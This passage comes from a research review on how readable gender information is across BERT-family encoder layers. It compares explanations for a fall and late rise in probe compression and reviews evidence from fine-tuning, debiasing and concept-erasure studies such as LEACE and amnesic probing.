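Pimentel and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants to measure information should use the best probe available, however complex. With a perfect probe that received every token's vector, the curve for gender could never rise from one layer to the next, and it would be flat if BERT loses nothing. The fall and rise therefore depend on the limits of the probe or on the vector it receives. Pimentel and colleagues accept that ease of extraction, which compression measures, is a separate and worthwhile question. Ease of extraction matters for systems that apply a simple classifier or a distance measure to the vectors. But it is a poor guide to privacy, since someone with a better probe might recover gender even from the layer where compression is lowest.

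Probing the same layers with a larger network would help show whether gender is hidden. If the score then dropped much less, the layers probably still encode gender, but in a form that the first probe could not easily use. The comparison would need plenty of labelled biographies, because a larger network may need more examples to learn.

### Information in other vectors

Even a perfect probe cannot use vectors it does not receive. Suppose a researcher gives the probe only the average of a text's token vectors, and gender affects one number in each vector. If the text is about a woman, that number is +v at the pronoun and −v at "surgeon". If it is about a man, the signs are reversed. The table uses v = 2 and a text with only these two tokens.

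| Person | Pronoun | "surgeon" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Man | −2 | 2 | 0 |

Either token's vector reveals gender perfectly, but the average is 0 for everyone, so no probe can learn anything from it.

One round of attention can undo the cancellation. Suppose both tokens give a weight of 0.75 to the pronoun and 0.25 to "surgeon", attention passes the number on unchanged, and we ignore the feed-forward network and normalisation. For a woman, the result is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × (−2) = 1. Adding this to both tokens gives 3 and −1, with an average of 1. For a man, the average is −1. Gender can now be read perfectly from the average, which was impossible one layer earlier, although the layer as a whole has gained no information.

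Exact cancellation would be a coincidence in a real model. If the two numbers were 2 and −1.9, their average would keep a small trace, 0.05, and the information would be hidden as well as moved. No study of gender cited here has tested whether BERT's token vectors cancel in this way. BERT's pretraining tasks never use the average, so training doesn't directly encourage or prevent cancellation.

Probing each token separately would show whether information has moved. If a probe could still read gender easily from the pronoun's vector at the layer where the average scored lowest, cancellation or dilution in the average would be the likely cause of the low score. The same test would work for [CLS], where a probe can read gender only after it has moved there from other tokens.

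### The [CLS] vector and the late rise

The [CLS] vector holds no information about gender at the input, and in every layer it can gain new information about the text only through attention. How easily a probe can read gender from [CLS] therefore depends partly on which tokens [CLS] attends to.

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, measured how widely each of the 144 attention heads in BERT-base spreads its attention. They ran the model on 1,000 random Wikipedia passages of at most 128 tokens each and computed the entropy of each head's attention weights. Entropy is zero if all the weight is on one token and highest if every token gets the same weight.

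In most layers, attention from [CLS] was about as widely spread as attention from other tokens. In the last layer it was spread more widely, with an average entropy of 3.89 nats, equivalent to an even spread over about 49 tokens. An even spread over 128 tokens would give 4.85 nats. Clark and colleagues call the last-layer attention "very broad" and link it to next-sentence prediction, which uses the top-layer [CLS] vector and so needs a summary of the whole input.

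In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention goes to the separator token [SEP]. Over 90% of the attention from [SEP] goes to itself and the other separator, so it probably takes in little from the rest of the text. Clark and colleagues suspect that heads attend to [SEP] when their usual function doesn't apply. In support, they found that from layer 5 onwards, small changes in attention to [SEP] had little effect on the model's word predictions.

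An invented example shows how this could affect gender. A biography has 72 ordinary tokens, four of them pronouns, plus [CLS] and [SEP]. If [CLS] puts 70% of its attention on the two special tokens and spreads the rest evenly over the text, the four pronouns together receive 1.7%. If it attends evenly to all 74 tokens, they receive 5.4%. By the last layer, the vectors for words such as "surgeon" may also contain gender information from the pronouns, so broad attention would collect it from many positions.

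A late rise in compression could therefore come from [CLS] gathering information from the whole text, without the encoder singling out or amplifying gender. If so, other facts about the person should also become easier to read from [CLS] at the same layer.

This explanation has several weaknesses. Broad attention in the last layer can explain only the final step of the curve, so if compression in BERT-base is lowest at layer 10, something else must cause any rise between layers 10 and 11. Clark and colleagues studied only BERT, but RoBERTa and Jina Embeddings also have a late rise. RoBERTa's training includes no next-sentence prediction, so something else would have to make its [CLS] vector summarise the text. The training of Jina Embeddings shapes the average of the token vectors.

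Attention to [SEP] can explain why [CLS] would fail to gain information, but it explains the early fall less well. If the middle layers add little to [CLS], gender should stay about as readable as before, unless the feed-forward networks and normalisation weaken the earlier information. This explanation therefore fits BERT-base, where compression may start low and stay low until the top, better than BERT-large, where compression starts high.

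Clark and colleagues found that some heads in BERT-base's first layer attend very broadly and output roughly an unordered mixture of all the words in the text. If [CLS] received this mixture, a probe should be able to detect some gender information in layer 1, yet Zakizadeh and Pilehvar report no compression in the initial layers. The gender signal in the mixture may be too weak for the probe to detect, or the probe may have received a different vector.

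### Why an untrained model can score higher

A probe can read gender from an untrained model because the biographies contain pronouns. This does not explain why the untrained model scores higher than the trained one near the low point. The two models may differ there because they distribute their attention differently.

Training normally starts from small random weights, so the dot products of queries and keys are small at first. Softmax turns these near-zero scores into nearly equal attention weights. For example, a token whose score is 0.3 higher than another's gets only about 35% more weight. Every token, including [CLS], therefore receives roughly an average of the whole text. In the invented biography, the four pronouns would together get about 5% of the attention weight in every layer.

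The random matrices scramble this average in the same way for every text, so many occurrences of "she" shift it in one direction and many occurrences of "he" shift it in another. A linear probe can learn the difference. An untrained encoder thus gives the probe a rough word count, which reveals gender well in biographies that repeat a pronoun in most sentences.

Training makes attention selective. Clark and colleagues found heads in BERT that follow particular grammatical relations. One, in layer 8, links direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, while words that are not nouns mostly attend to [SEP]. Selective attention helps predict missing words, but it means that tokens no longer draw evenly on the whole text. In the middle layers, a trained [CLS] vector may therefore receive less information from the pronouns than an untrained one does. It may then receive more than the untrained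 one in the top layers, where attention broadens.

The RoBERTa results from Orgad and colleagues fit this explanation. Compression from the final [CLS] vector was 5.61 with random weights and 10.12 after pretraining. Random attention must have carried everything the probe learned from the untrained model into the [CLS] vector. If the untrained curve is roughly level, as in Voita and Titov's experiments with ELMo, the trained model would fall below it at any layer where its compression was under about 5.6. The axis of the 2025 RoBERTa graph is marked from 2 to 10, so the graph could include such a layer.

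The pretrained value is also close to the top of that axis, but this match is weaker evidence than it looks that Zakizadeh and Pilehvar probed the [CLS] vector. Orgad and colleagues probed a test set of about a quarter of the biographies, minus some they removed to balance the genders within each profession. Compression tends to rise with the number of examples, so if Zakizadeh and Pilehvar used all 396,347 biographies, the same vector should give a higher value in their study.

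No one appears to have tested the explanation directly by comparing how much attention [CLS] gives to pronouns in trained and untrained encoders. A simple experiment would be to replace the trained attention weights from [CLS] with equal weights in one middle layer. If gender then became easier to read from [CLS] at that layer, selective attention would be at least part of the cause.

### What mean pooling would predict

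If Zakizadeh and Pilehvar averaged the token vectors instead, the late rise and the untrained model's advantage would need different explanations. Gender should then be easy to read from the input and at least the first few layers. The broad attention of [CLS] in the top layers would hardly matter, because it directly changes only one of about 74 vectors in the average, or none if they left out the special tokens.

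| | [CLS] vector | Mean pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Input | no information about gender | gender already readable |
| Trained model, lower layers | depends on how much attention reaches the pronouns | high at first |
| Possible cause of a fall | other content outweighs gender in [CLS] | pronoun vectors take on other content, or token vectors partly cancel |
| Untrained model | readable from layer 1, then roughly level | readable from the input, then roughly level |
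| Possible cause of a late rise | [CLS] gathers information from the whole text | gender becomes clearer in many token vectors at once |

With mean pooling, the untrained model could still score higher near the low point. Its random layers mix the words without giving any of them more weight, so the average stays close to a word count. A trained model changes each vector according to its context, which may make the simple difference between "she" and "he" harder for the probe to detect. The late rise would then require a change in a large share of the tokens. For example, their vectors might again show more clearly which word is at each position.

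The two columns differ most clearly at the input, so adding probe scores for the starting vectors to the published curves would show which column applies, with little extra work.

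## Abstraction and the rebuilding of words

Gender becomes harder to read and then easier again across the layers, even though the encoder cannot have lost much information about it. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar suggest that the early layers shift from specific attributes such as gender towards general linguistic features. A rival explanation is that masked language modelling trains the top layers to predict the word at each position. If so, gender becomes easier to read near the top only because words in general, including "she" and "he", become easier to read there.

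### The abstraction argument

The abstraction argument has three premises:

- The lower layers build general linguistic features, such as parts of speech and grammatical relations.
- Building these features takes little information about gender.
- Information that a layer does not need becomes harder to read from its vectors.

If all three are true, gender should become harder to read over the lower layers. Explaining the late rise also requires assuming that gender is useful in the top layers. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar did not test any of these steps.

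### Where linguistic features appear

The best-known evidence that lower layers build general features comes from Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*. They probed BERT for eight kinds of linguistic information. One of their methods gives the probe the starting vectors, then adds one layer at a time and records how much each layer improves the score. If Δₗ is the gain from layer l, the average position of the gains is

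E = Σ l·Δₗ / Σ Δₗ

For example, gains of 6, 3 and 1 points from layers 1, 2 and 3 give a weighted average layer of 1.5. By this measure, parts of speech came first, followed by phrases, grammatical relations, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same person or thing).

The order held only on average. In a sentence about a player who "smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probe first labelled Toronto as a place. It changed the label to an organisation, the sports team, only after the model had identified Toronto as the thing being "smoked".

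Later studies weakened the result. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, found that the average layer depends on how many words an example spans. Grammatical relations had a lower average layer than name labelling at every length they compared, but the order reversed when they compared long grammatical relations with short names. By varying the mix of lengths, they could put seven tasks in 196 different orders.

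Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, reanalysed Tenney and colleagues' results and called the evidence for a pipeline "at best, inconclusive". They also reanalysed an earlier study of ten properties in BERT-base. Probes for sentence length and for the words a sentence contains did best at layers 3 and 4. Most probes for grammar and meaning did best between layers 6 and 9, with no clear separation between the two. Accuracy on verb tense differed by only 0.3 percentage points between layers 6 and 11.

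Some later evidence is positive. In *Probe-Less Probing of BERT's Layer-Wise Linguistic Knowledge with Masked Word Prediction*, Aoyama and Schneider (2022) studied the words BERT predicts at each layer and found a similar ordering, though the layers involved differed between categories of words.

Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, give the most useful comparison with gender, because they measured compression with the online code and Pilehvar was a co-author. They probed BERT-base for five kinds of linguistic information, including grammatical relations and coreference. Compression started relatively low, peaked in the middle layers and declined towards the last layer, roughly the reverse of the curve that Zakizadeh and Pilehvar describe for gender.

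The contrast broadly fits the abstraction argument, but gender is hardest to read near the final layers, where linguistic features have probably started to become harder to read too. If attention to general features pushed gender out, gender should be hardest to read in the middle layers, where those features are clearest.

### English grammar uses gender

The premise that general linguistic features need little gender information is doubtful for English. In "Maria phoned Tom because she was late", the pronoun's gender is the main clue that Maria was late. Linking pronouns to people is a standard linguistic task, and it came last in Tenney and colleagues' order. If the model links pronouns in its upper layers, its lower layers have to preserve gender information.

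Biographies rarely pose this problem, since most of their pronouns refer to one person. But a pretrained encoder applies the same weights to every text, so it cannot have learned to discard gender information only where it is obvious who a pronoun refers to.

The objection doesn't refute the abstraction argument, because the model needs gender for only a few tokens. Gender could stay easy to read from the vectors for "Maria", "Tom" and "she" while the [CLS] vector or the average came to reflect other things. But the broader claim that the layers as a whole come to encode gender less would have to be dropped.

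The remaining premise, that unneeded information becomes harder to read, may not hold either. Training penalises only wrong predictions, not leftover information, and residual connections carry that information forward unless terms added by later layers obscure it.

### The missing comparison attribute

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar probed only for gender, so their results cannot show whether gender changes across the layers differently from other information carried by individual words.

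In the control task that Voita and Titov ran on ELMo, the codelength for random tags rose from 302,000 bits at layer 0 to 515,000 at layer 1 and 717,000 at layer 2. For real part-of-speech tags, the codelengths were 173,000, 96,000 and 115,000. An arbitrary property of words thus became harder to read with each layer, even though it had nothing to do with gender or any other social category.

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) found a similar split in 25 newer and older models. They used a single word's vector to predict the word's dictionary form ("walk" for both "walk" and "walked") and its inflection, such as past tense or plural. The table gives the accuracy of their linear probe on English text at five depths.

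| | Input | 25% | 50% | 75% | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, dictionary form | 85.8% | 77.3% | 66.5% | 56.4% | 50.7% |
| BERT-large, dictionary form | 89.6% | 82.0% | 73.7% | 58.5% | 53.1% |
| DeBERTaV3-large, dictionary form | 91.4% | 80.5% | 67.3% | 48.2% | 30.9% |
| BERT-base, inflection | 93.4% | 97.1% | 97.7% | 96.6% | 95.1% |
| BERT-large, inflection | 93.8% | 97.2% | 97.8% | 96.6% | 94.9% |

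A word's identity becomes much harder to decode in higher layers, while its grammatical form stays easy to decode throughout. Gender in English could follow either pattern, because pronouns mark it much as verbs mark tense, but only through the choice of word, such as "he" or "she". The early fall that Zakizadeh and Pilehvar report for gender looks more like the pattern for word identity.

Li and Subramani also tested two text-generating models, OLMo-2 and Pythia, at several points during pretraining. In both, the dictionary form was easier to read early on than later. This may help explain why gender is easier to read from an untrained encoder than from a trained one near the low point. Pretraining may make all words harder to identify in those layers, in which case the deficit isn't specific to gender. Nobody appears to have tested this in an encoder.

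An easy and direct control would be to replace every "and" with "&" in a random half of the same biographies. A probe would then predict which version a text uses, with the same vectors and block sizes as for gender. The difference occurs often, has no social meaning and leaves no clues in the rest of the text. If its compression also fell and then rose, there would be little reason to think that the encoder treats gender differently from other attributes. The biographies also come with occupation labels, which would allow a second comparison without new data.

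### How word identity falls and recovers

The rival explanation comes from the 2019 study in which Voita and colleagues followed individual tokens through transformers. They trained models on masked language modelling, next-word prediction and translation. The models had the same design (six layers and vectors of 512 numbers), training text and starting weights, so differences between them should come from the task.

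They wanted to know how much a token's vector reveals about which token it is. Estimating this directly from 512 continuous numbers is impractical, so they simplified the vectors:

1. They took the 1,000 most frequent words and word fragments and collected the vectors of 5 million occurrences at each layer.
2. They sorted the vectors at each layer into 10,000 clusters of similar vectors.
3. They replaced each vector with the number of its cluster and used the mutual information between clusters and tokens as the score.

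Suppose the only tokens are "she" and "he", and both are equally common. If every cluster contains just one of them, the cluster identifies the token and the score is 1 bit. If every cluster is a three-to-one mixture, the score drops to about 0.19 bits, and if every cluster is an even mixture, it is zero.

In the next-word model, the score fell steadily from the bottom layer to the top. It also fell in the translation model, but much less. In the masked language model, it fell over the lower layers and then recovered in the top two. Voita and colleagues call the first stage context encoding, in which a token's vector takes in information about its surroundings and becomes less specific to the word. They call the second stage token reconstruction, in which the vector again shows which word it is.

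The recovery follows from the training task. Training leaves some of the tokens to be predicted unchanged and replaces others at random, so the model must be able to predict the original word at any position. When Voita and colleagues looked only at randomly replaced tokens, information about the input word declined across the layers while information about the original word increased. The top layers therefore represent the model's prediction of the original word, which for an ordinary "she" in a biography will usually be "she".

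A second test, which did not use clusters, gave almost the same curves. For each of 100 words, Voita and colleagues mixed 1,000 occurrences with 9,000 occurrences of the ten words whose starting vectors were closest. They checked how often a vector's nearest neighbours belonged to the same word. This test is more relevant to gender because it shows whether the model confuses similar words, such as "is" and "was". For "she", the similar words would probably include "he".

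Neither test proves that a vector lost information and regained it. Clusters and nearest neighbours reflect the largest differences between vectors. If context accounts for more of those differences in the middle layers, the word's identity may still be there in a less prominent form, which would be enough to slow a probe down.

### From words to gender

"He" and "she" are among the most frequent words in English, so they should follow the curve for frequent tokens. As their vectors take in more context, a probe needs more examples to tell them apart, and compression falls. When the top layers rebuild the words, they become easier to tell apart again, and compression rises. This explanation doesn't require the encoder to treat gender differently from any other distinction between common words.

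Mean pooling includes the rebuilt pronouns directly in the average. The [CLS] vector has no word of its own to rebuild, so it would have to get the clearer signal through attention, one layer later.

The position of the low point fits reasonably well. In the six-layer model, the recovery started after layer 4. If recovery always takes two layers, the low point would be at layer 10 of BERT-base and layer 22 of BERT-large, close to the final layers, as Zakizadeh and Pilehvar describe. If it takes a third of the model's depth, the low points would be at layers 8 and 16, which matches their description less well.

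The evidence from BERT itself is less favourable. In Li and Subramani's results, the dictionary form becomes harder to read from the lower layers to the upper ones, and the last layer of both BERT models has the lowest accuracy of the five depths. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) reports that BERT's token vectors stay close to their starting vectors up to layer 4, after which the share of tokens that can be identified by this similarity declines steadily. A trained method could still identify most tokens at every layer. But when it was trained only on layer 1, it identified fewer than 70% of tokens at layers 11 and 12, so the way vectors encode a word's identity changes across the layers.

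These results don't rule out rebuilding for pronouns. Li and Subramani's English data consist of nouns, verbs and adjectives, with thousands of dictionary forms, many of them rare. A probe that identifies only half of these words could still separate "she" from "he" almost perfectly. Their results also cover only five depths, so BERT-base could have a low point at layer 10 or 11 and recover slightly by layer 12, though not to its layer 9 level. BERT applies one more small transformation to the top-layer vectors before it predicts words, so some of the rebuilding may happen after the last layer that researchers probe.

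The height of the final peak is harder to explain. At best, rebuilding makes the words in the text as clear as they were in the starting vectors. If a probe on the average of the starting vectors scored well below 23, rebuilding the pronouns would not by itself explain why BERT's last layer reaches that level. The model might also have spread gender to other tokens, or made the difference between "she" and "he" larger relative to everything else in the vector. The published curves apparently leave out the starting vectors, so we can't tell from them whether rebuilding is enough.

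### What the two explanations predict

The explanations of the early fall overlap, because Voita and colleagues also describe vectors that become more general in the lower layers, which one could reasonably call abstraction. The explanations differ on whether the layers abstract from gender in particular, and on whether the late rise amplifies gender or only makes words recognisable again.

| Test | If the encoder singles out gender | If the top layers rebuild words |
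|---|---|---|
| "and" against "&" in the same biographies | little or no fall and rise | a fall and rise like the one for gender |
| Encoder trained to spot replaced words | a late rise if the task makes use of gender | a weak late rise or none |
| Model trained to predict the next word | a late rise if gender helps the prediction | no late recovery of the words in the text |
| Gender of a text's author | a fall and rise | no clear fall and rise, since no single word states it |

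Existing results bear on the last two rows. In Llama, which predicts the next word, gender associated with a name was easiest to read at layer 5 of 28, and Lauscher and colleagues found only a weak upward tendency for the author's gender in most encoders. Both results fit the rebuilding of words better. However, newer next-word models do not all behave like the one from 2019. In Gemma-2-2B, the accuracy Li and Subramani measured for dictionary forms fell to 69.4% halfway through the layers, rose to 79.2% at three quarters of the depth and ended at 72.8%. Word identity can therefore partly recover without masked language modelling.

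### The clue from DeBERTaV3

DeBERTaV3 is trained to detect substituted words, so its top layers don't have to rebuild the original word. If rebuilding causes the late rise, the rise should be weaker in DeBERTaV3. The base version often revealed more about authors in its lower layers, which fits this prediction.

This is suggestive at most. No single word states the author's gender, so rebuilding words should affect it only slightly in any model.

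Li and Subramani's accuracies for dictionary forms provide a second hint. Over the last quarter of the layers, accuracy fell by 17 points in DeBERTaV3-large but by only 5 to 6 points in the two BERT models, where it had fallen faster in the previous quarter. The top layers of BERT may be partly restoring words while those of DeBERTaV3 are not. But the decline also slowed in a small English model trained to predict the next word, so masked language modelling is not necessarily the reason.

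ELECTRA, which introduced replaced-token detection, would allow a cleaner test because its base version has the same number of layers and vector width as BERT-base. Fayyaz and colleagues found that ELECTRA's linguistic information is concentrated in higher layers than BERT's. They suggest that rebuilding the input is a surface task, which reduces the linguistic information in BERT's final layers, whereas spotting replacements requires the model to keep using context. But compression for linguistic information also declines towards ELECTRA's last layer, so rebuilding the input can't be the only cause of such a decline.

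Probing ELECTRA on the biographies would show whether gender still becomes easier to read in the upper layers. A flat or falling curve would support the word-rebuilding explanation, but a late rise would be harder to interpret. To detect that "he" has replaced "she", ELECTRA has to compare the pronoun with the rest of the text, and that comparison could itself make gender prominent in the upper layers.

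### The clue from Jina Embeddings

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar also report a late rise in Jina Embeddings. This is evidence against the explanation above, because the later part of the model's training matches pairs of texts and doesn't reward the top layers for predicting words.

The rise could be left over from the earlier masked language modelling, but further training often changes the top layers considerably. When Fayyaz and colleagues trained BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA to judge whether one sentence follows logically from another, linguistic information usually became concentrated in lower layers, because the final layers lost much of it.

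Matching texts could also produce a late rise by itself. A question about a female surgeon is more likely to match a text that uses "she" than one that uses "he", so gender helps the model bring matching texts together. In that case, the late rises in Jina Embeddings and BERT would look alike but have different causes. The result is therefore evidence that the rebuilding of words doesn't fully explain the late rise in all the models, but it is only weak evidence about the role of that process in BERT and RoBERTa.

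### Recent work on middle layers

Li and Subramani cite two recent studies that may support the abstraction argument, but they present both as research on modern generative models, so the findings may not apply to BERT. Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe a "high-dimensional abstraction phase" in the early-to-middle layers of models such as Llama and OLMo. In *Layer by Layer*, by Skean and colleagues (2025), middle layers often produced vectors that were more useful across tasks than those of the last layer.

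Li and Subramani's own measurements include encoders. They counted how many independent directions are needed to capture most of the variation between a layer's vectors. In BERT, this number declined gradually with depth. In GPT-2 and some Qwen and Pythia models, one or two directions were enough in the middle layers. This apparently extreme compression coincides with a few huge values in the vectors, which reached about 8,000 in one Qwen model. Such values can dominate the variation even if the model hasn't formed a more abstract summary of the text.

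BERT therefore shows no sharp bottleneck in its middle layers that could explain the low point in gender information. Even a clear abstraction phase like Llama's would come too early, since gender is hardest to read near the top layers.

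## Whether the late rise serves later tasks

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar offer a different explanation for the late rise. The upper layers may restore gender information because later tasks, such as classifying documents, can use it. A high probe score can't confirm this, because a probe may detect information that those tasks don't use.

### What could use gender in the top layers

Pretraining ends before anyone chooses a later task. It penalises only errors on the pretraining tasks, so it can't have prepared BERT to rank job applicants or sort biographies. If the gender information is used, it must be either for the pretraining tasks or by a classifier added afterwards. In the second case, the information would be a by-product of pretraining.

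Gender is useful in pretraining because a model needs it to restore a hidden "her" or "his". This overlaps with the rebuilding of words, but gender also helps to predict words such as "actress" that the rest of the text only suggests. Encoding gender in the [CLS] vector can also help with BERT's next-sentence task, since a passage about Maria is more likely to continue with "She" than with "He".

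Researchers can test whether a later task uses gender by training an encoder on that task and probing it again. If the task relies on gender, gender should stay easy to read from the encoder.

### What fine-tuning does to the top layers

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar fine-tuned BERT-base, BERT-large and RoBERTa-base to predict which of 28 occupations a biography describes. After five passes over the data, they measured compression at every layer. Gender became much harder to read in all three models, especially in the final layers, where it had been easiest to read.

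In many cases, compression fell below the random baseline. The baseline models here differ from those in the main experiment because they started from random weights and then received the same occupation training. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar conclude that fine-tuning may actively suppress gender in favour of features that help with the task.

Orgad and colleagues obtained a similar result for RoBERTa's last [CLS] vector. Fine-tuning on occupations reduced compression from 10.12 to 4.12, below the 5.61 of an encoder with random weights and no fine-tuning. The probe needed about 0.24 bits per label after fine-tuning, up from 0.10. But accuracy at predicting occupations rose from 82.4% with a classifier on top of the unchanged encoder to 86.1% with the fine-tuned model.

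The encoder predicted occupations better once gender was harder to read. This is surprising if later tasks use gender, because many occupations in the biographies are mostly male or mostly female, so gender should help predict them.

Other tasks have a similar effect on information about a text's author. Lauscher and colleagues probed versions of RoBERTa-large that other developers had fine-tuned on six tasks, including question answering, sentiment analysis and part-of-speech tagging. They expected some of this training to bring out information about gender and age, which can help with sentiment analysis, but none of it did. Some tasks made the author's gender harder to predict, mostly in the last 5 to 10 of the 24 layers. They conclude that fine-tuning overwrites this knowledge.

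Fine-tuning can also make gender easier to extract from a model's vectors. Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on coreference, then masked the pronouns in test sentences and probed the vectors of profession words for each profession's stereotypical gender. Compression, which is higher when gender is easier to extract, rose from 0.96, slightly worse than guessing, to 1.98. Training on coreference rewards the association because a stereotype can help a model guess whom "she" refers to.

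The direction of the change therefore depends on the task. The top layers adapt to the new training objective, so the gender information in a pretrained encoder does not indicate what a later task needs.

### A classifier can ignore gender and then relearn it

Orgad and colleagues also compared how easily gender could be extracted to how biased the occupation predictions were. For each profession, they subtracted the share of men the model classified correctly from the share of women it classified correctly. They then correlated these gaps with the percentage of women in each profession. A correlation of 0 means the errors don't follow the gender balance of the professions. A correlation near 1 means the model does relatively better on women in mostly female professions and on men in mostly male ones.

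They fine-tuned RoBERTa on four versions of the biographies:

- the original texts;
- an oversampled set, which repeats biographies until each profession has as many women as men;
- a subsampled set, which drops biographies to reach the same balance;
- a scrubbed set, without first names or words such as "she" and "husband".

Afterwards, they froze each encoder and trained a new classification layer on the original biographies.

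| Fine-tuning data | Compression | Bias correlation | After retraining the classification layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Subsampling cut the correlation by more than half, but gender stayed almost as easy to read. The difference between 4.12 and 3.57 is well within the variation across ten runs. The new classification layer restored most of the bias, so the encoder had kept information that its first classifier barely used. Orgad and colleagues call such debiasing superficial.

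A test without fine-tuning separates the encoder's role from the classifier's even more clearly. Orgad and colleagues left the pretrained encoder unchanged, so compression was 10.12 throughout, and trained only a linear classifier. The correlation was 0.84 with the original biographies and 0.16 with the subsampled ones, and accuracy was slightly higher with the subsampled ones (83.1% against 82.4%). The same vectors can therefore support a classifier that follows the gender balance closely or one that hardly does. With the subsampled biographies, gaps between women and men remained but favoured the majority gender less consistently.

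The scrubbed texts gave the lowest compression, yet the correlation fell only from 0.76 to 0.70. Correlation does not measure the size of the gaps, whose absolute values summed across professions fell from 2.39 with the original texts to 2.02 with the scrubbed ones. Subsampling reduced the total further, to 1.60.

Orgad and colleagues don't make clear whether they used scrubbed or original biographies for the scrubbed model's probe. If they used scrubbed ones, part of the fall to 1.70 reflects the missing pronouns. They report that a probe still identified gender with 68.8% accuracy after scrubbing, down from 90.7% before. The remaining clues included differences in wording within a single profession. Among nurses, for example, "midwife" was associated with women and "emergency" with men.

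Compression was a better predictor of the bias a new classifier would learn than of the existing classifier's bias. Across the fine-tuned models, it accounted for about 5% of the variation in the correlation measure before retraining and 30% afterwards. A high value at the last layer is best understood as a measure of the potential for a classifier to learn bias, which matters most when someone reuses the encoder with a new classifier and unbalanced data.

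Work on debiasing before fine-tuning supports the same conclusion. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) found in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* that reducing bias in a pretrained model may not improve its behaviour after fine-tuning, and that choosing the fine-tuning data carefully is more promising. But pretraining still matters, because they also found that simple changes to how often words occur together in the fine-tuning data don't reduce bias in a pretrained model.

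### What debiasing shows about the source of the signal

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar tested four ways of reducing bias without training on a later task. Counterfactual data augmentation usually swaps gendered words in the training text, so that "She is a surgeon" also appears as "He is a surgeon". But Zakizadeh and Pilehvar describe it as replacing gendered words with neutral ones. Another method adds dropout during training. The other two work only on a finished model. One trains small add-on modules on the altered text, and the other removes gender-related directions from the vectors.

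The timing made a large difference. The table gives last-layer compression for the versions whose exact values the paper reports.

| Model | Change | Compression | Bits per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | none | 23.08 | 0.043 |
| BERT-large | altered words throughout training | 11.98 | 0.083 |
| BERT-large | altered words in extra training afterwards | 20.34 | 0.049 |
| BERT-base | none | 23.47 | 0.043 |
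| BERT-base | added dropout in extra training afterwards | 24.63 | 0.041 |

Altering the words throughout training nearly doubled the number of bits the probe needed. This suggests that part of the late rise comes from patterns in the pretraining text, such as which words often appear near "she". If the top layers learned those patterns throughout pretraining, a little extra training would not easily undo them.

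Even so, the probe saved more than 90% of the bits that guessing would take. The pronouns in the biographies are available to the model whatever text it learned from, and pretraining seems to affect how prominently they appear in the last layer. The description of the method doesn't make clear whether the altered text replaced "she" and "he" with neutral words. If it did, the model also had less practice in telling the two words apart, which could lower compression by itself.

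Each version was trained only once, so the small increase from 23.47 to 24.63 could be due to chance. The fall from 23.08 to 11.98 is probably too large to be explained by chance.

Bias in the model's word predictions didn't follow compression. On DiFair, which measures gender neutrality, BERT-large scored 58.70 before any change. Altering the words throughout training raised the score to 84.26, and altering them afterwards raised it to 84.56. The two versions scored nearly the same, although gender was much easier to read from the second. In BERT-base, added dropout improved the scores on all three benchmarks while making gender slightly easier to read. Gender can therefore remain readable in a model's last layer even when the model relies on it less to predict words.

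### Removing gender from the last layer

A more direct way to test use is to remove the information and see what gets worse. *LEACE* (2023) introduces a method that removes everything a linear probe could use while changing the vectors as little as possible. A linear probe can do no better than guess exactly when the average vector is the same for women and men. The method makes these averages equal:

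r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here x is a text's vector and μ is the average of these vectors over all texts. W rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the direction linked to gender, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. With two gender labels, the method removes only one direction.

The test used BERT's last-layer [CLS] vector and the same collection of biographies. Removing gender lowered the accuracy of an occupation classifier only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between the shares of women and men classified correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084. So the classifier had been using gender, but gender contributed little to its accuracy. *Analyzing Gender Representation in Multilingual Models* (2022) found a similar result with another removal method. On English biographies, accuracy in predicting gender fell from 99.3% to 53.7%, but accuracy in predicting profession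 fell only from 79.9% to 78.1%.

When *LEACE* refitted the classifier to the altered vectors, accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158. The method equalises the average vectors of women and men overall, but not within each profession. Female and male surgeons, for example, can still have different average vectors, which can let a refitted linear classifier regain some bias.

LEACE also leaves information that only a nonlinear probe can detect. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that such a probe could still recover gender with 96.3% accuracy from GloVe, an older kind of word vector, after LEACE was applied.

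These experiments test what a later classifier uses. To test what the pretraining task uses, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (*Amnesic Probing*, 2020) removed grammatical properties from BERT-base and measured how well it still predicted words. They trained a linear classifier to find a property, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated this until no such classifier did better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

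A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the most common answer. Removing this information from BERT's last layer did not reduce its accuracy at predicting visible words, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Removing information about broad parts of speech lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while random deletions lowered it only to 89.7%. Across six properties, how easily a probe could detect a property had almost no correlation with how much it mattered for word prediction.

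Part of the damage came from the removal method. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment and found that the original method needed 240 deletions to remove 12 parts of speech and 765 to remove a finer set of 45 tags, in vectors of 768 numbers. Making 765 random deletions did even more harm. With LEACE, 12 deletions lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 90.2%, while 12 random deletions left it at 94.0%. BERT uses parts of speech to predict words, but the effect is much smaller than the first experiment suggested.

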